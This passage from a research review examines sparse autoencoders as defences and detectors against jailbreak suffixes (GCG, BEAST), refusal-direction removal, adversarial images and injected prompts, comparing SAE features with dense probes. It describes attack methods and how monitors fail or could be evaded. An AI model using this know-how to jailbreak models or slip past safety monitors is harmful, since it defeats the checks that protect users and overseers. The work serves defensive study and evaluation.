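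Reconstruction error may fall because the activations use fewer dimensions. Suppose one network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and another stores 10 features in 2. Both have five features per dimension, but a dictionary with eight active features can rebuild almost any two-dimensional activation, so the second network's error would be far lower even though its features overlap just as much. Similarly, in weight-decay experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, attacks followed the overlaps more closely as the activations used fewer dimensions. Lower reconstruction error can therefore accompany either more or less interference.

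Lower reconstruction error helps a monitor whatever its cause, because the dictionary captures more of the activation. Lower error does not show that the features have become easier to interpret, and Gorton and Lewis did not test whether they had.

### Which features disappear

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to share the same space. Using the same kind of toy network, Elimadi labelled 30 features robust and multiplied their values by 6, then labelled the other 70 non-robust and multiplied theirs by 0.2. Elimadi tested four levels of sparsity, chosen from the range in which robust networks consistently drop more features than ordinary ones.

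The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels, so low amplitude alone cannot explain why the adversarially trained network dropped them.

The perfect match is less surprising given the sizes of the attack and the features. At the highest sparsity, the attacker may move the input a distance of up to about 0.9. An active non-robust feature has a value of about 0.19 and an active robust one about 5.7, so the attacker can create or erase any single non-robust feature but can change a robust one by only about a sixth. Keeping the non-robust features also does little to reduce the loss. Because the loss squares each error, failing to rebuild a robust feature adds 900 times as much to it as failing to rebuild a non-robust one.

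The tradeoff is harder for real classifiers, which lose accuracy when they stop using non-robust features. Elimadi's networks only reconstruct their inputs and don't predict labels. Real features also probably vary gradually in strength rather than falling into two groups with a thirtyfold gap. Elimadi calls the setup an approximation and notes that the outcome can depend on the ratio between the two amplitudes.

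In another of Elimadi's experiments, every feature had the same amplitude, and robust networks still dropped more features than ordinary ones. The robust networks tended to keep features arranged in opposite pairs, which interfere little. Since the features were equally strong, the choice of which to drop must have depended on how the network arranged them. Together the experiments make it plausible that robust training reduces the number of features a model represents, but they don't show that a real model would drop the ones people can't interpret.

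### A robust language model

A follow-up, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), applies SAEs to adversarially trained language models, apparently for the first time. Elimadi continued training copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on a billion tokens. One copy was trained normally and the others adversarially. The attacks perturbed each token's input vector by up to a tenth of the vectors' average length. They raised the prediction loss by 0.36 in the most robust copy, compared with 1.64 in the normally trained one.

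Elimadi then trained matching dictionaries of 12,288 features on both copies. Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model in the original units, and about 12% lower after rescaling the activations. On a test of completing sentences with the correct one of two names, both models were right more than 99% of the time. Across all the prompts, however, the robust model used 1,196 different features at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary model. Both dictionaries had the same average number of active features per token, so the difference is in the variety of features used.

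The robust model was also simpler to explain in detail. Elimadi looked for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduced a given share of each model's behaviour on the names test. Reproducing 95% took 2,000 connections in the robust model and 16,000 in the ordinary one. At 70%, however, the ordinary model needed fewer, 512 compared with 1,000.

Robust training lowered the model's score from 0.67 to 0.44 on a test in which it had to complete a range of years with a later year. Variation in the robust model's activations was also concentrated in fewer directions, according to a separate measure that needs no SAE. Elimadi takes this as confirmation that the representation is simpler, but it also fits the alternative explanation for the lower reconstruction error. An attacker using a chat window can't enter a perturbed vector directly. The study did not test jailbreaks or try to detect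 attacks, so it leaves open whether the shorter feature list would help with either.

A simpler representation can also help an attacker who has the model's weights. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) studied Llama 2 7B after training that perturbed its internal activations. The training concentrated the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests more heavily in a few directions. The model became better at withstanding attacks that removed refusal directions taken from other models, but when the attack used its own refusal direction, it was more vulnerable than models trained by the two other methods in the comparison.

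### Dictionaries trained for robustness

A robust model does not guarantee a robust dictionary. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that small changes to the input could alter the features that SAEs detected, across several language models and datasets. Training the dictionary itself with the min-max objective might keep its features stable under attack, but nobody appears to have published such a dictionary.

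The closest work concerns ordinary changes in the data. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, randomly replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...". This breaks up combinations of words that often occur together, which an SAE may otherwise merge into one overly specific feature. They trained classifiers on the features and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the classifiers' training data. The average AUROC rose by about 1.5 points for Pythia-160M and 2.4 for Gemma-2-2B, but dense probes still did better. These gains may not carry over to crafted inputs, because an attacker would search for the worst case and the masking was random.

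### Running a model on rebuilt activations

A dictionary can also change a model's behaviour without retraining. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted an existing SAE into one layer of a language model so that all later layers received the reconstructed activation ĥ instead of h. Attacks then can't act through the reconstruction error, because later layers never receive it.

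Sparse reconstruction does not by itself remove interference. In the earlier worked example, the dictionary with the high threshold would pass on only the false target, at strength 0.6, so the attack would still succeed. With the low threshold, the rebuilt activation would contain both the 20 features and the false target, doubling the readout to 1.2. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether reconstruction protects a real model.

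Saiyed and colleagues tested six models with two automated attacks, GCG and BEAST, which add a string of characters (a suffix) to a harmful request. The attacker had full access to the modified model, including the dictionary. The median share of requests that produced a harmful reply fell from 55% to 19% for GCG and from 19% to 10% for BEAST. The results for individual models under GCG imply slightly different medians, 53% and 20%. They also show how uneven the protection was:

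| Harmful replies (%) | Unmodified: plain request | Unmodified: suffix made for it | With SAE: plain request | With SAE: suffix made for the unmodified model | With SAE: suffix made for the SAE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
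| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

In the two Llama rows, suffixes made for the SAE version worked worse against it than suffixes made for the unmodified model, when they should have worked at least as well. The most likely reason is that the search for suffixes got stuck, which means better ones may exist. In support of this, the search against the SAE version of Llama 3.1 8B ended with a 31% higher loss than the search against the unmodified model, and its successive steps pointed in more similar directions. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that the SAE constrains what attacks can do and note that it does not block gradients, but a search can fail even when gradients are available.

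An attacker could use whichever of the three kinds of input works best on each model. In that case the median falls from 53% to 25%, which is still a large reduction.

Saiyed and colleagues also checked whether a longer search would overcome the defence, using 50 prompts and two models. Tripling the number of search steps did not make suffixes built for the unmodified models more effective against the SAE versions. Their success rate stayed at 34% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 10% to 4% for Gemma-2 9B. The longer search did make suffixes built for the SAE versions much more effective against the unmodified models, raising their success rate from 24% to 64% for Llama. The check did not include a longer search aimed at the SAE version and tested on that same version, which is the most important case.

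### Protection or damage

The rate of harmful replies from Gemma-2 9B also fell from 29.6% to 1.8% on plain requests, which contain no attack. The SAE may have made the model refuse more often or answer less competently. Rebuilt activations lose information, as Gao and colleagues found with GPT-4, and a model that writes worse answers will also write fewer usable harmful ones. Saiyed and colleagues report no benchmark of ordinary ability that would separate these explanations.

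On Gemma-2 9B, suffixes made for the unmodified model succeeded 0.9% of the time when the dictionary averaged 11 active features, and 21.2% when it averaged 310. This difference fits either explanation, because a sparser dictionary removes more of whatever the suffix adds to the activation and also more of everything else.

The choice of layer mattered at least as much. In a separate test on Gemma-2 9B, the same kind of suffix succeeded 77.3% of the time without an SAE, but 0.9% of the time with a dictionary at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. However, with the dictionary at layer 5, the model gave harmful replies to 12.2% of plain requests, more than with the dictionary at layer 19 in the main experiment, though fewer than the unmodified model. Inserting an SAE can weaken a model's existing safety training. In Llama 3.1 8B, a dictionary at layer 27 raised the rate of harmful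 replies to plain requests from 18.8% to 23.9%.

The defence did much less against jailbreak prompts from existing collections, which were not optimised for these models. The average attack success rate was 23% without the SAE and 16% with it when graded by the HarmBench classifier, and 45% and 41% when graded by WildGuard. A simple check for refusal phrases counted about 96% of replies as successful attacks both with and without the SAE, which reflects the limits of the check more than the effect of the defence. The confidence intervals overlap for all three graders, so there is little evidence that the method helps against ordinary jailbreaks.

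### Features that attack suffixes share

Saiyed and colleagues also used the dictionaries to compare the attacks. For each suffix, they listed the most active features and measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of features in both by the number in either. Suffixes made for different models had an average overlap of 0.36 with one another and 0.09 with random text. If each list contained 80 features, two suffixes would share about 42, and a suffix and a random text would share about 13.

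Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks converge on a common set of features, but they report in their appendix that random texts overlap with each other by 0.33, almost as much as the suffixes do. For Mistral 7B, the random texts overlapped slightly more than the suffixes. Only Llama 3.1 8B showed clearly more overlap among suffixes, at 0.37 for GCG and 0.46 for BEAST, compared with 0.28 among random texts. Convergence would explain why a suffix made for one model sometimes works on another, and it would mean that a watchlist built from known suffixes could catch new ones.

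The low overlap between suffixes and random text is the more useful number for a detector, because it means the dictionary separates the two groups. It doesn't show that the shared features are related to jailbreaking, since they may simply reflect the gibberish in optimised suffixes. A filter that flags improbable text can exploit the same difference without a dictionary. To show that the features add something, a test would have to include strange but harmless inputs, such as code fragments and garbled text, and measure how many the detector flags.

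## Detecting perturbed images from the features they activate

A watchlist can catch a perturbed image only if the attack changes the feature activations, not just the reconstruction error. So before comparing detectors, we need to know whether attacks on images change those activations.

### Whether the attack reaches the features

In an appendix, Stevinson and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. They used its image encoder, a 12-layer vision transformer, and public dictionaries that expand its 768-dimensional activations into 49,152 features. They attacked ImageNet photographs by changing each colour value by at most 2% of its range, and collected 10,000 pairs of a clean image and a successfully attacked copy. They also replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured how often the model still named the right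 class.

| Correct answers (%) | No SAE | SAE at layer 2 | SAE at layer 5 | SAE at layer 8 | SAE at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 86 |
| Attacked images | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Images with random noise | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 85 |

Between 89% and 99% of the attacks still worked after reconstruction from the dictionary's features. A reconstruction depends only on which features are active and how strongly. So if the model classifies a reconstructed clean image correctly but its reconstructed attacked copy incorrectly, the two images must differ in which features they activate or how strongly.

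This argument has a gap at the early layers. A vision transformer processes one token per image patch plus a summary token, and the dictionaries cover either the summary token or the average of the patches. An attack could bypass an early dictionary through tokens that dictionary doesn't cover. Layer 11 is the last layer, so no later layer can carry the attack from other tokens into the summary token, yet 89% of attacks still succeeded with the reconstruction there. The attacks that failed are weak evidence that the reconstruction filters out attacks, since it also spoiled the results for 14% of the clean images.

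In Saiyed and colleagues' experiments on language models, rebuilding the activations stopped many attack suffixes from working, but here it stopped almost none of the image attacks on CLIP. This makes reconstruction a poor defence for CLIP, but it also suggests that the features retain information a detector could use.

### Telling an attack from noise

Features can be used to detect an attack only if it changes them differently from harmless alterations, such as the sensor noise, compression and blur common in photographs. Stevinson and colleagues therefore compared the features of clean, attacked and randomly noisy images. They counted the active features, measured how many a clean image shared with its altered copy, and compared the features' average strengths. They repeated this at several layers, with a high and a low threshold for counting a feature as active.

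They describe the work as a preliminary test of whether the approach is feasible, and present most of the results as histograms, without stating a conclusion or a detection rate. The accuracy figures do show that noise and attacks affect the model's answers very differently, since the model still classified 98% of the noisy images correctly.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) also found a difference between clean and attacked images inside CLIP. It used a low-pass filter to remove progressively more fine detail from 1,000 ImageNet images. CLIP's representation hardly changed for clean images or images with random noise, but it changed abruptly for attacked images once the medium and fine detail was gone. The experiment used no dictionary, so it can't show which features differ, if any.

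In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Tseng (2025) found that SAE features can identify images unlike a model's training data. A detector built on these features might therefore flag an unaltered X-ray if the model wasn't trained on X-rays.

### How SAEgis selects and counts features

SAEgis, published in May 2026, is the most complete test of the idea so far. It trains its sparse autoencoder (SAE) on ordinary activations and uses attacked images only to choose which features to monitor.

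For each image, every feature receives a score:

score = (peak strength) × log(spatial extent)

The peak strength is the feature's highest value on any image token, and the spatial extent is the number of image tokens on which it is active. The logarithm stops widespread features from dominating. For a feature that peaks at 3, increasing the extent from 10 tokens to 100 only doubles the score, from roughly 7 to roughly 14.

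The watchlist consists of the 256 features whose average score rises most from the clean images to the attacked ones. SAEgis has to rely on these averages because a perturbation contains no written word to look for. In typographic attacks, a written word in the picture misleads the model, so features that respond to text are an obvious place to start. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results in defending against such attacks by intervening on features.

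To check a new image, SAEgis counts the watchlist features active on each image token, regardless of how strongly they activate, and averages the counts. It flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set using only clean development images, so that 2% of them exceed it.

The full version repeats this at three places in the model and averages the results. It uses the first block of the vision encoder, which receives the image almost unprocessed; a later block of the encoder; and the projection layer, which converts visual information into a form the language model can use. The single-layer version uses only the projection layer.

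Choosing the watchlist takes few attacked images. In one test at the projection layer, 10 attacked and 800 clean images were enough for an F1 score of around 80%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that really are attacked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

The experiments used three collections of images: NIPS17, from a competition on adversarial attacks; LLaVA, from the training data of a vision-language model; and a set of medical images. The attacks were SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The in-domain tests used images from the same collection to choose the watchlist and to test. The cross-domain tests used a different collection for each step, and one of the two was always the medical set.

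SAEgis was compared with two other detectors. The dense baseline uses the model's activations directly, without a dictionary, and also has a single-layer and a three-layer version. The other detector, *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), asks the model an irrelevant question such as "Is there a clock?" and records the model's attention to each image token as it begins to answer. A linear classifier then uses these attention patterns, not the answer, to distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

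| Average results (%) | In-domain precision | In-domain recall | In-domain F1 | Cross-domain precision | Cross-domain recall | Cross-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 93.1 | 96.2 | 94.4 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 98.1 | 89.9 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Dense, three layers | 97.6 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 71.4 | 99.9 | 82.2 |
| Dense, one layer | 98.3 | 88.4 | 93.0 | 67.8 | 92.5 | 75.1 |
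| PIP | 97.8 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 70.4 | 79.4 |

The dictionary brings no advantage on familiar kinds of image, where the three-layer dense baseline scores slightly higher, though the gap is too small to mean much. On unfamiliar kinds, SAEgis scores 12 F1 points higher than the dense baseline and 15 points higher than PIP.

The dense baseline's F1 of 82.2 is weaker than it seems, because a detector that flags every image would score 66.7 on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with 50% precision and 100% recall. In some tests, the dense baseline came close to flagging everything. After the move from medical images to LLaVA images, for example, its precision fell to about 51% for two of the three attacks, so it flagged around 95% of the clean images.

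The dense activations may still carry the signal despite this failure. The baseline may score attacked images higher than clean ones but use a threshold that is too low for the new collection. An operator could fix that by resetting the threshold on clean images of the new kind, without needing any attacked ones. AUROC would show whether the scores still separate the two groups, whereas precision, recall and F1 measure performance only at the threshold in use. SAEgis's advantage may therefore be more stable counts across kinds of images. This stability is valuable because a deployed model receives all kinds of images, and an operator can't recalibrate for each kind.

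SAEgis has the same problem to a lesser degree. In one failure at the projection layer, the clean medical images activated more watchlist features than the clean LLaVA images used to set the threshold, and precision fell to 69.1%. In another failure, the counts were lower instead, and the detector missed a third of the attacks.

These results come from small tests of one 3-billion-parameter model. The published figures are consistent with test sets of 100 attacked and 100 clean images. If a detector catches 96 of 100 attacked images, its true recall could be between about 90% and 98%. PIP's figures also imply exactly two false alarms in each of the 27 tests, including those on unfamiliar images. A threshold chosen in advance would be very unlikely to produce the same count every time, so it was probably set on the test images. If so, that choice fixed PIP's false positive rate, and its high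 cross-domain precision is little evidence of how it would perform on new images.

### Attacks missing from the selection set

To find out whether a watchlist carries over to new attacks, the SAEgis experiments chose features using SSA-CWA and then tried to detect M-Attack and FOA-Attack. Recall at the projection layer collapsed:

| Recall (%), features chosen with SSA-CWA | NIPS17 | LLaVA | Medical |
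|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, projection layer only | 35 | 58 | 30 |
| M-Attack, first vision block only | 91 | 98 | 83 |
| M-Attack, three layers | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| FOA-Attack, projection layer only | 37 | 56 | 28 |
| FOA-Attack, first vision block only | 90 | 98 | 83 |
| FOA-Attack, three layers | 98 | 98 | 91 |

The overlap between the watchlists may explain this. In the first vision block, many of the 256 features chosen for SSA-CWA also appeared on the lists for the other two attacks. The lists overlapped less deeper in the model, although M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which are similar in design, shared most of their features at every depth. According to the SAEgis paper, the early features respond to fine textures and edges common to many perturbations, while later layers reflect how each attack shifts the model's overall representation of the image.

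If that is right, the layer that generalises best is also the most likely to react to harmless texture from film grain or heavy compression. The in-domain, cross-domain and cross-attack tests do not measure this.

Averaging over layers restores the lost recall, and can do so even when every layer performs poorly alone. On the medical images with M-Attack, recall was 56% for the later vision block and 30% for the projection layer, but 88% for the two together. This is probably because an attack raises the counts in both layers, whereas a clean image with a high count in one layer often has a normal count in the other. Averaging would then make the counts for clean images vary less, which allows a lower threshold.

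The dictionary contributes little to this improvement. The dense baseline's recall on the NIPS17 images fell to 3% and 4% with one layer but was 100% for both attacks with three. Its F1 averaged 98.0 over all six tests, compared with 97.2 for SAEgis. For new attacks on familiar images, reading several layers matters more than using a dictionary.

Nobody in these experiments tried to fool the model while also keeping the 256 features inactive.

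### Other detectors without a dictionary

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary alongside a dense probe on robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attack was a conspicuous printed-style patch in the camera image rather than a faint perturbation. The researchers trained an SAE on recordings of normal operation, then switched the patch on and off while the robot worked in simulation. Several features became more active when the patch was on and less active when it was off.

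Yet Horiba and colleagues detected the patch with a linear probe on the dense activations, and used the dictionary to decide what to suppress after an alarm. When the patch appeared three times in a run, the probe had a recall of 82% and a false positive rate of 0.39%. With ten appearances, recall was 85% and the false positive rate was 0.71%. They used a single patch for each model, so the probe may have learned to recognise that patch. They leave unseen attacks to future work.

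One can also get a readable description of an image without training a dictionary. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measures how closely CLIP matches an image to 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other everyday subjects. It condenses the pattern of matches into 43 numbers and trains a small neural network to recognise attacks from them. The network was trained only on PGD attacks, but its AUROC on four other attacks was between 0.90 and 0.998, depending on the images and the version of CLIP. When the attacks also targeted the detector, AUROC dropped to between 0.77 and 0.86.

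The most useful addition to the basic pattern was a measure of how much it changed when the image was slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, this raised recall from 74% to 88% at a 5% false positive rate. The result agrees with the filtering experiment on CLIP, where attacked images were also more fragile than clean ones. However, the full detector processes four versions of every image and takes about 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for a simple check of the model's confidence.

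A detector's score can also depend heavily on the test images. With the same version of CLIP and the same attack, that confidence check had an AUROC of 0.58 on one collection and 0.995 on another. SAEgis and the phrase-based detector were tested on different models, images and attacks, so their scores can't be compared directly.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The earlier calculation of false alarms assumed that one input in 1,000 was crafted. If only one in 10,000 is crafted, a service that receives a million images gets 100 crafted ones and 999,900 ordinary ones. A detector with a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 2%, the target that SAEgis uses, would raise 96 true alarms and 19,998 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real.

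The 2% target applies to the clean images used to set the threshold, and on unfamiliar images the real rate is higher. We can work it out from the cross-domain results. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images,

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the three-layer version of SAEgis, this gives 0.962 × 0.069 / 0.931 = 0.071, or about 7 false alarms per 100 clean images. Across the individual tests, the implied rate ranges from 1 to 22 per 100. For the three-layer dense baseline, it is about 40 per 100.

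| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the target) | 96 | 19,998 | 208 |
| 7% (cross-domain) | 96 | 69,993 | 729 |
| 0.01% | 96 | 100 | 1 |

The same detector's precision thus falls from 93% in the laboratory to about 0.14% in this example. Zhang and colleagues measured a milder form of this effect. On one attack that PIP had not been trained on, its precision was 90.9% with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. With only 100 attacked images and the same number of clean ones, precision was 50%, because true alarms fell from 1,000 to 100 while false alarms stayed at 100.

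For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Current tests are far too small to measure a rate that low. Even a detector that flags none of 100 clean images could have a false positive rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would have to run the detector on about 30,000 varied clean images without a false alarm.

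A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate could still be useful as a first filter. An alarm raises the odds that an image is crafted 48-fold (96% divided by 2%), which may justify a slower second check. In the example, that check would examine about 20,000 images instead of a million. At the cross-domain false-alarm rate, it would examine about 70,000, and an alarm would raise the odds only about 14-fold. Refusing every flagged image would be much harder to justify, since nearly all the refusals would affect ordinary users.

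## Sparse features and dense probes as detectors of jailbreaks and injected instructions

To test whether a dictionary helps with detection on text, researchers can run a model on labelled prompts and train two classifiers, a dense probe on the activations h and another classifier on the SAE features z. They then test both on prompts from datasets that neither saw in training. If the dense probe does at least as well, there is little reason to use a dictionary just for detection.

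The SAE computes its features z from the activation h, so the features can't contain information that the activation lacks. A dictionary can only help by making the right pattern easier to learn. A classifier limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to fit coincidental patterns in its training prompts, so any advantage should appear when training examples are scarce or when the test prompts differ from the training prompts.

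### Early results and stronger baselines

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary experiments at Anthropic that seemed to show such an advantage. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They used an 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet, and included extra biology text in the dictionaries' training data.

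The features worked best with max-pooling, which records each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Pooled this way, they matched or slightly outperformed the activations on other synthetic prompts, but did slightly worse on prompts written by people. The difference was clearest on prompts in other languages and encodings, such as Korean and base64, where the features reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the activations.

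Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for the same advantage in 113 classification tasks, including identifying front-page headlines and judging grammar. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this method with five kinds of classifier trained on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

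With so many methods, some will win by luck on any given task. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, first from the dense classifiers alone and then with the SAE classifiers added, and compared the test scores. An SAE classifier scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't improve results on average when there were few training examples, unequal classes or wrong labels. On eight tasks with altered test prompts, logistic regression on activations generalised better overall than the SAE classifiers.

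These classifiers use only the last token of each prompt, whereas Bricken and colleagues pooled over all tokens. Pooling raised the share of tasks on which the features beat the dense baseline from 2.2% to 19.6%, but that baseline still used a single token. Bricken and colleagues also max-pooled their activations, which is a poor way to combine them because a high value in one dimension of an activation rarely means anything by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better dense baseline that learns two vectors, one to weight each token and one to extract the signal from it. The features' share of wins then fell to 8.7%. The pooled comparison covered only 60 randomly chosen tasks, so different results on a few of them would change these percentages noticeably.

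Baseline strength may also explain one of the conflicting results mentioned earlier. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE features outperformed hidden states on safety-related text, but according to Kantamneni and colleagues, the dense baselines in that study used only one token.

The advantage on translated text is harder to dismiss, though it may depend on the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words. Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary trained on data that was 90% biology text, which may have led it to learn the relevant concepts instead of particular words.

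### Jailbreaks that the classifier has not seen

Results on general classification tasks are weak evidence of how well a method detects jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a test on which they expected a dictionary to do well. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent on about 4,000 prompts, with harmful requests from HarmBench and ordinary ones from Alpaca. Some of the harmful requests used one of four jailbreaks. The prompts also included harmless tasks that look harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 test prompts came from different collections and included two jailbreaks absent from the training set, as well as different harmless tasks that look harmful.

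A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Classifiers with around 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite from a classifier built on a few meaningful features.

Rahman extended the comparison to eight detection methods, six datasets and four models in a benchmark called SAEGuardBench. The dense probes scored higher on every model:

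| Model | AUROC, dense probe | AUROC, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the dense probe rates a random safe prompt as more likely to be unsafe than a random unsafe one about 5% of the time, compared with 29% for the feature-based classifier. The gap persisted with other layers, wider dictionaries, nonlinear classifiers and transfer between datasets. The gap is smallest for the largest model but largest for the second largest, so the table shows no clear effect of scale. The score of 0.477 for Llama-3.1-8B is slightly worse than guessing. A classifier can score this low if it learns a pattern that fails or reverses on the test data, so the result does not show that the model's features contain no information about whether a prompt is unsafe.

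These tests mostly measure how well a detector recognises harm rather than crafted inputs. Smith and colleagues label a prompt by what the user wants, whether or not the jailbreak works. A probe that detected the underlying request despite the jailbreak would therefore score perfectly, even if it did not represent the jailbreak itself.

### What reconstruction discards

Rahman attributes the gap to the SAE's training objective. An SAE reduces its training loss most by reconstructing the directions along which activations vary most. A classifier needs directions that separate the two groups widely relative to the spread within each group, and these can have low variance.

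Suppose safe prompts average −0.5 along some direction and unsafe ones +0.5, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. This direction alone gives an AUROC of 0.9998, and a dense probe can give it a large weight. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, the variance along the direction is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29. If the total variance of the activation is 1,000, an SAE that ignores the direction adds only 0.03% of that variance to its reconstruction error.

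The sparsity penalty gives the SAE a positive reason to leave weak signals out. Take a feature whose direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other active features. If its true strength is a and the SAE reports z, its contribution to the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. Weak features therefore disappear, and strong ones come out too low by λ/2. A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, but it drops any feature that isn't among the k strongest.

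Rahman looked for the lost signal in the part of activation space that separates safe from unsafe prompts. One direction there accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction and 58% of the variance in the reconstruction error. This fits the explanation, since the SAE failed to reconstruct much of the variation along that direction.

Rahman also trained a classifier on the SAE features and raw activations together. It recovered between 88% and 106% of the dense probe's performance, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than it seems about why the features alone did poorly, because the combined input contains the whole activation, and a classifier that ignored the features would recover 100% whatever the reason. The results below 100% suggest that thousands of extra inputs can make learning harder, while those above 100% suggest that the features sometimes help a little.

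Training a probe on the reconstruction ĥ is a cleaner test, because ĥ has the same format as h and differs only in what the SAE lost. Smith and colleagues found that this lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, which is a substantial drop for a probe that had scored 0.999. The information the SAE discarded was therefore mostly the kind that helps a detector generalise.

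The experiments at Anthropic support the same conclusion. Where classifiers trained on features did worse than those trained on activations, adding a prediction from the reconstruction error eliminated the difference. A classifier trained on the reconstruction error alone performed about as well as one trained on features or activations. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty leaves part of every active feature in the error. That matches the calculation above, in which each active feature's value is too low by λ/2.

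Information can also disappear when the SAE sets weak matches to zero. If a feature's match is −0.1 on one prompt and −5 on another, both become zero in z, while a dense probe can still use the difference. This loss can matter because jailbreaks can succeed by suppressing features that refusal depends on. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) found this in five models from three families, using transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input. A suppressed safety feature is absent from the list of active features, just as it is on a harmless request. Checking only for features that attacks activate would miss the suppression, though a classifier might detect a harmful topic without the usual safety features.

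Better reconstruction may not be enough, because the dictionary may also have learned the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial setting where those features were known. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few features. Smith and colleagues list this among several possible causes and suspect a mixture.

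A reader made a similar objection in reply to Kantamneni and Engels's *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* (2025), arguing that even an ideal dictionary could do worse than a dense probe if the model does not represent the target with a few features at the chosen layer. The dense probe can still combine many features that are each weakly related to the target. This is a good defence of dictionaries as a way to study models, but it doesn't help someone who needs a detector, because a concept spread over hundreds of features is no easier to monitor than the activation itself.

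### Testing on datasets left out of training

A detector's score also depends on how the tester divides the data. In ordinary cross-validation, the tester splits a collection into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so the test prompts are new but come from the same sources as the training prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how misleading this can be for prompt classifiers. The study combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and ordinary text. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly just by recognising its source.

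Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a classifier on all datasets except one and tests it on the one left out. For a dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. On a set of attempts to extract a secret password, accuracy was 99.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same set and 79.4% when it had not.

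SAE features did worse than activations here too, with an AUROC of 0.838. That is still far above the 0.477 in Rahman's benchmark for Llama-3.1-8B, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. The features came from layer 27 of the model and the activations in the main comparison from layer 31. This difference does not explain the gap, since dense probes did about equally well at both layers:

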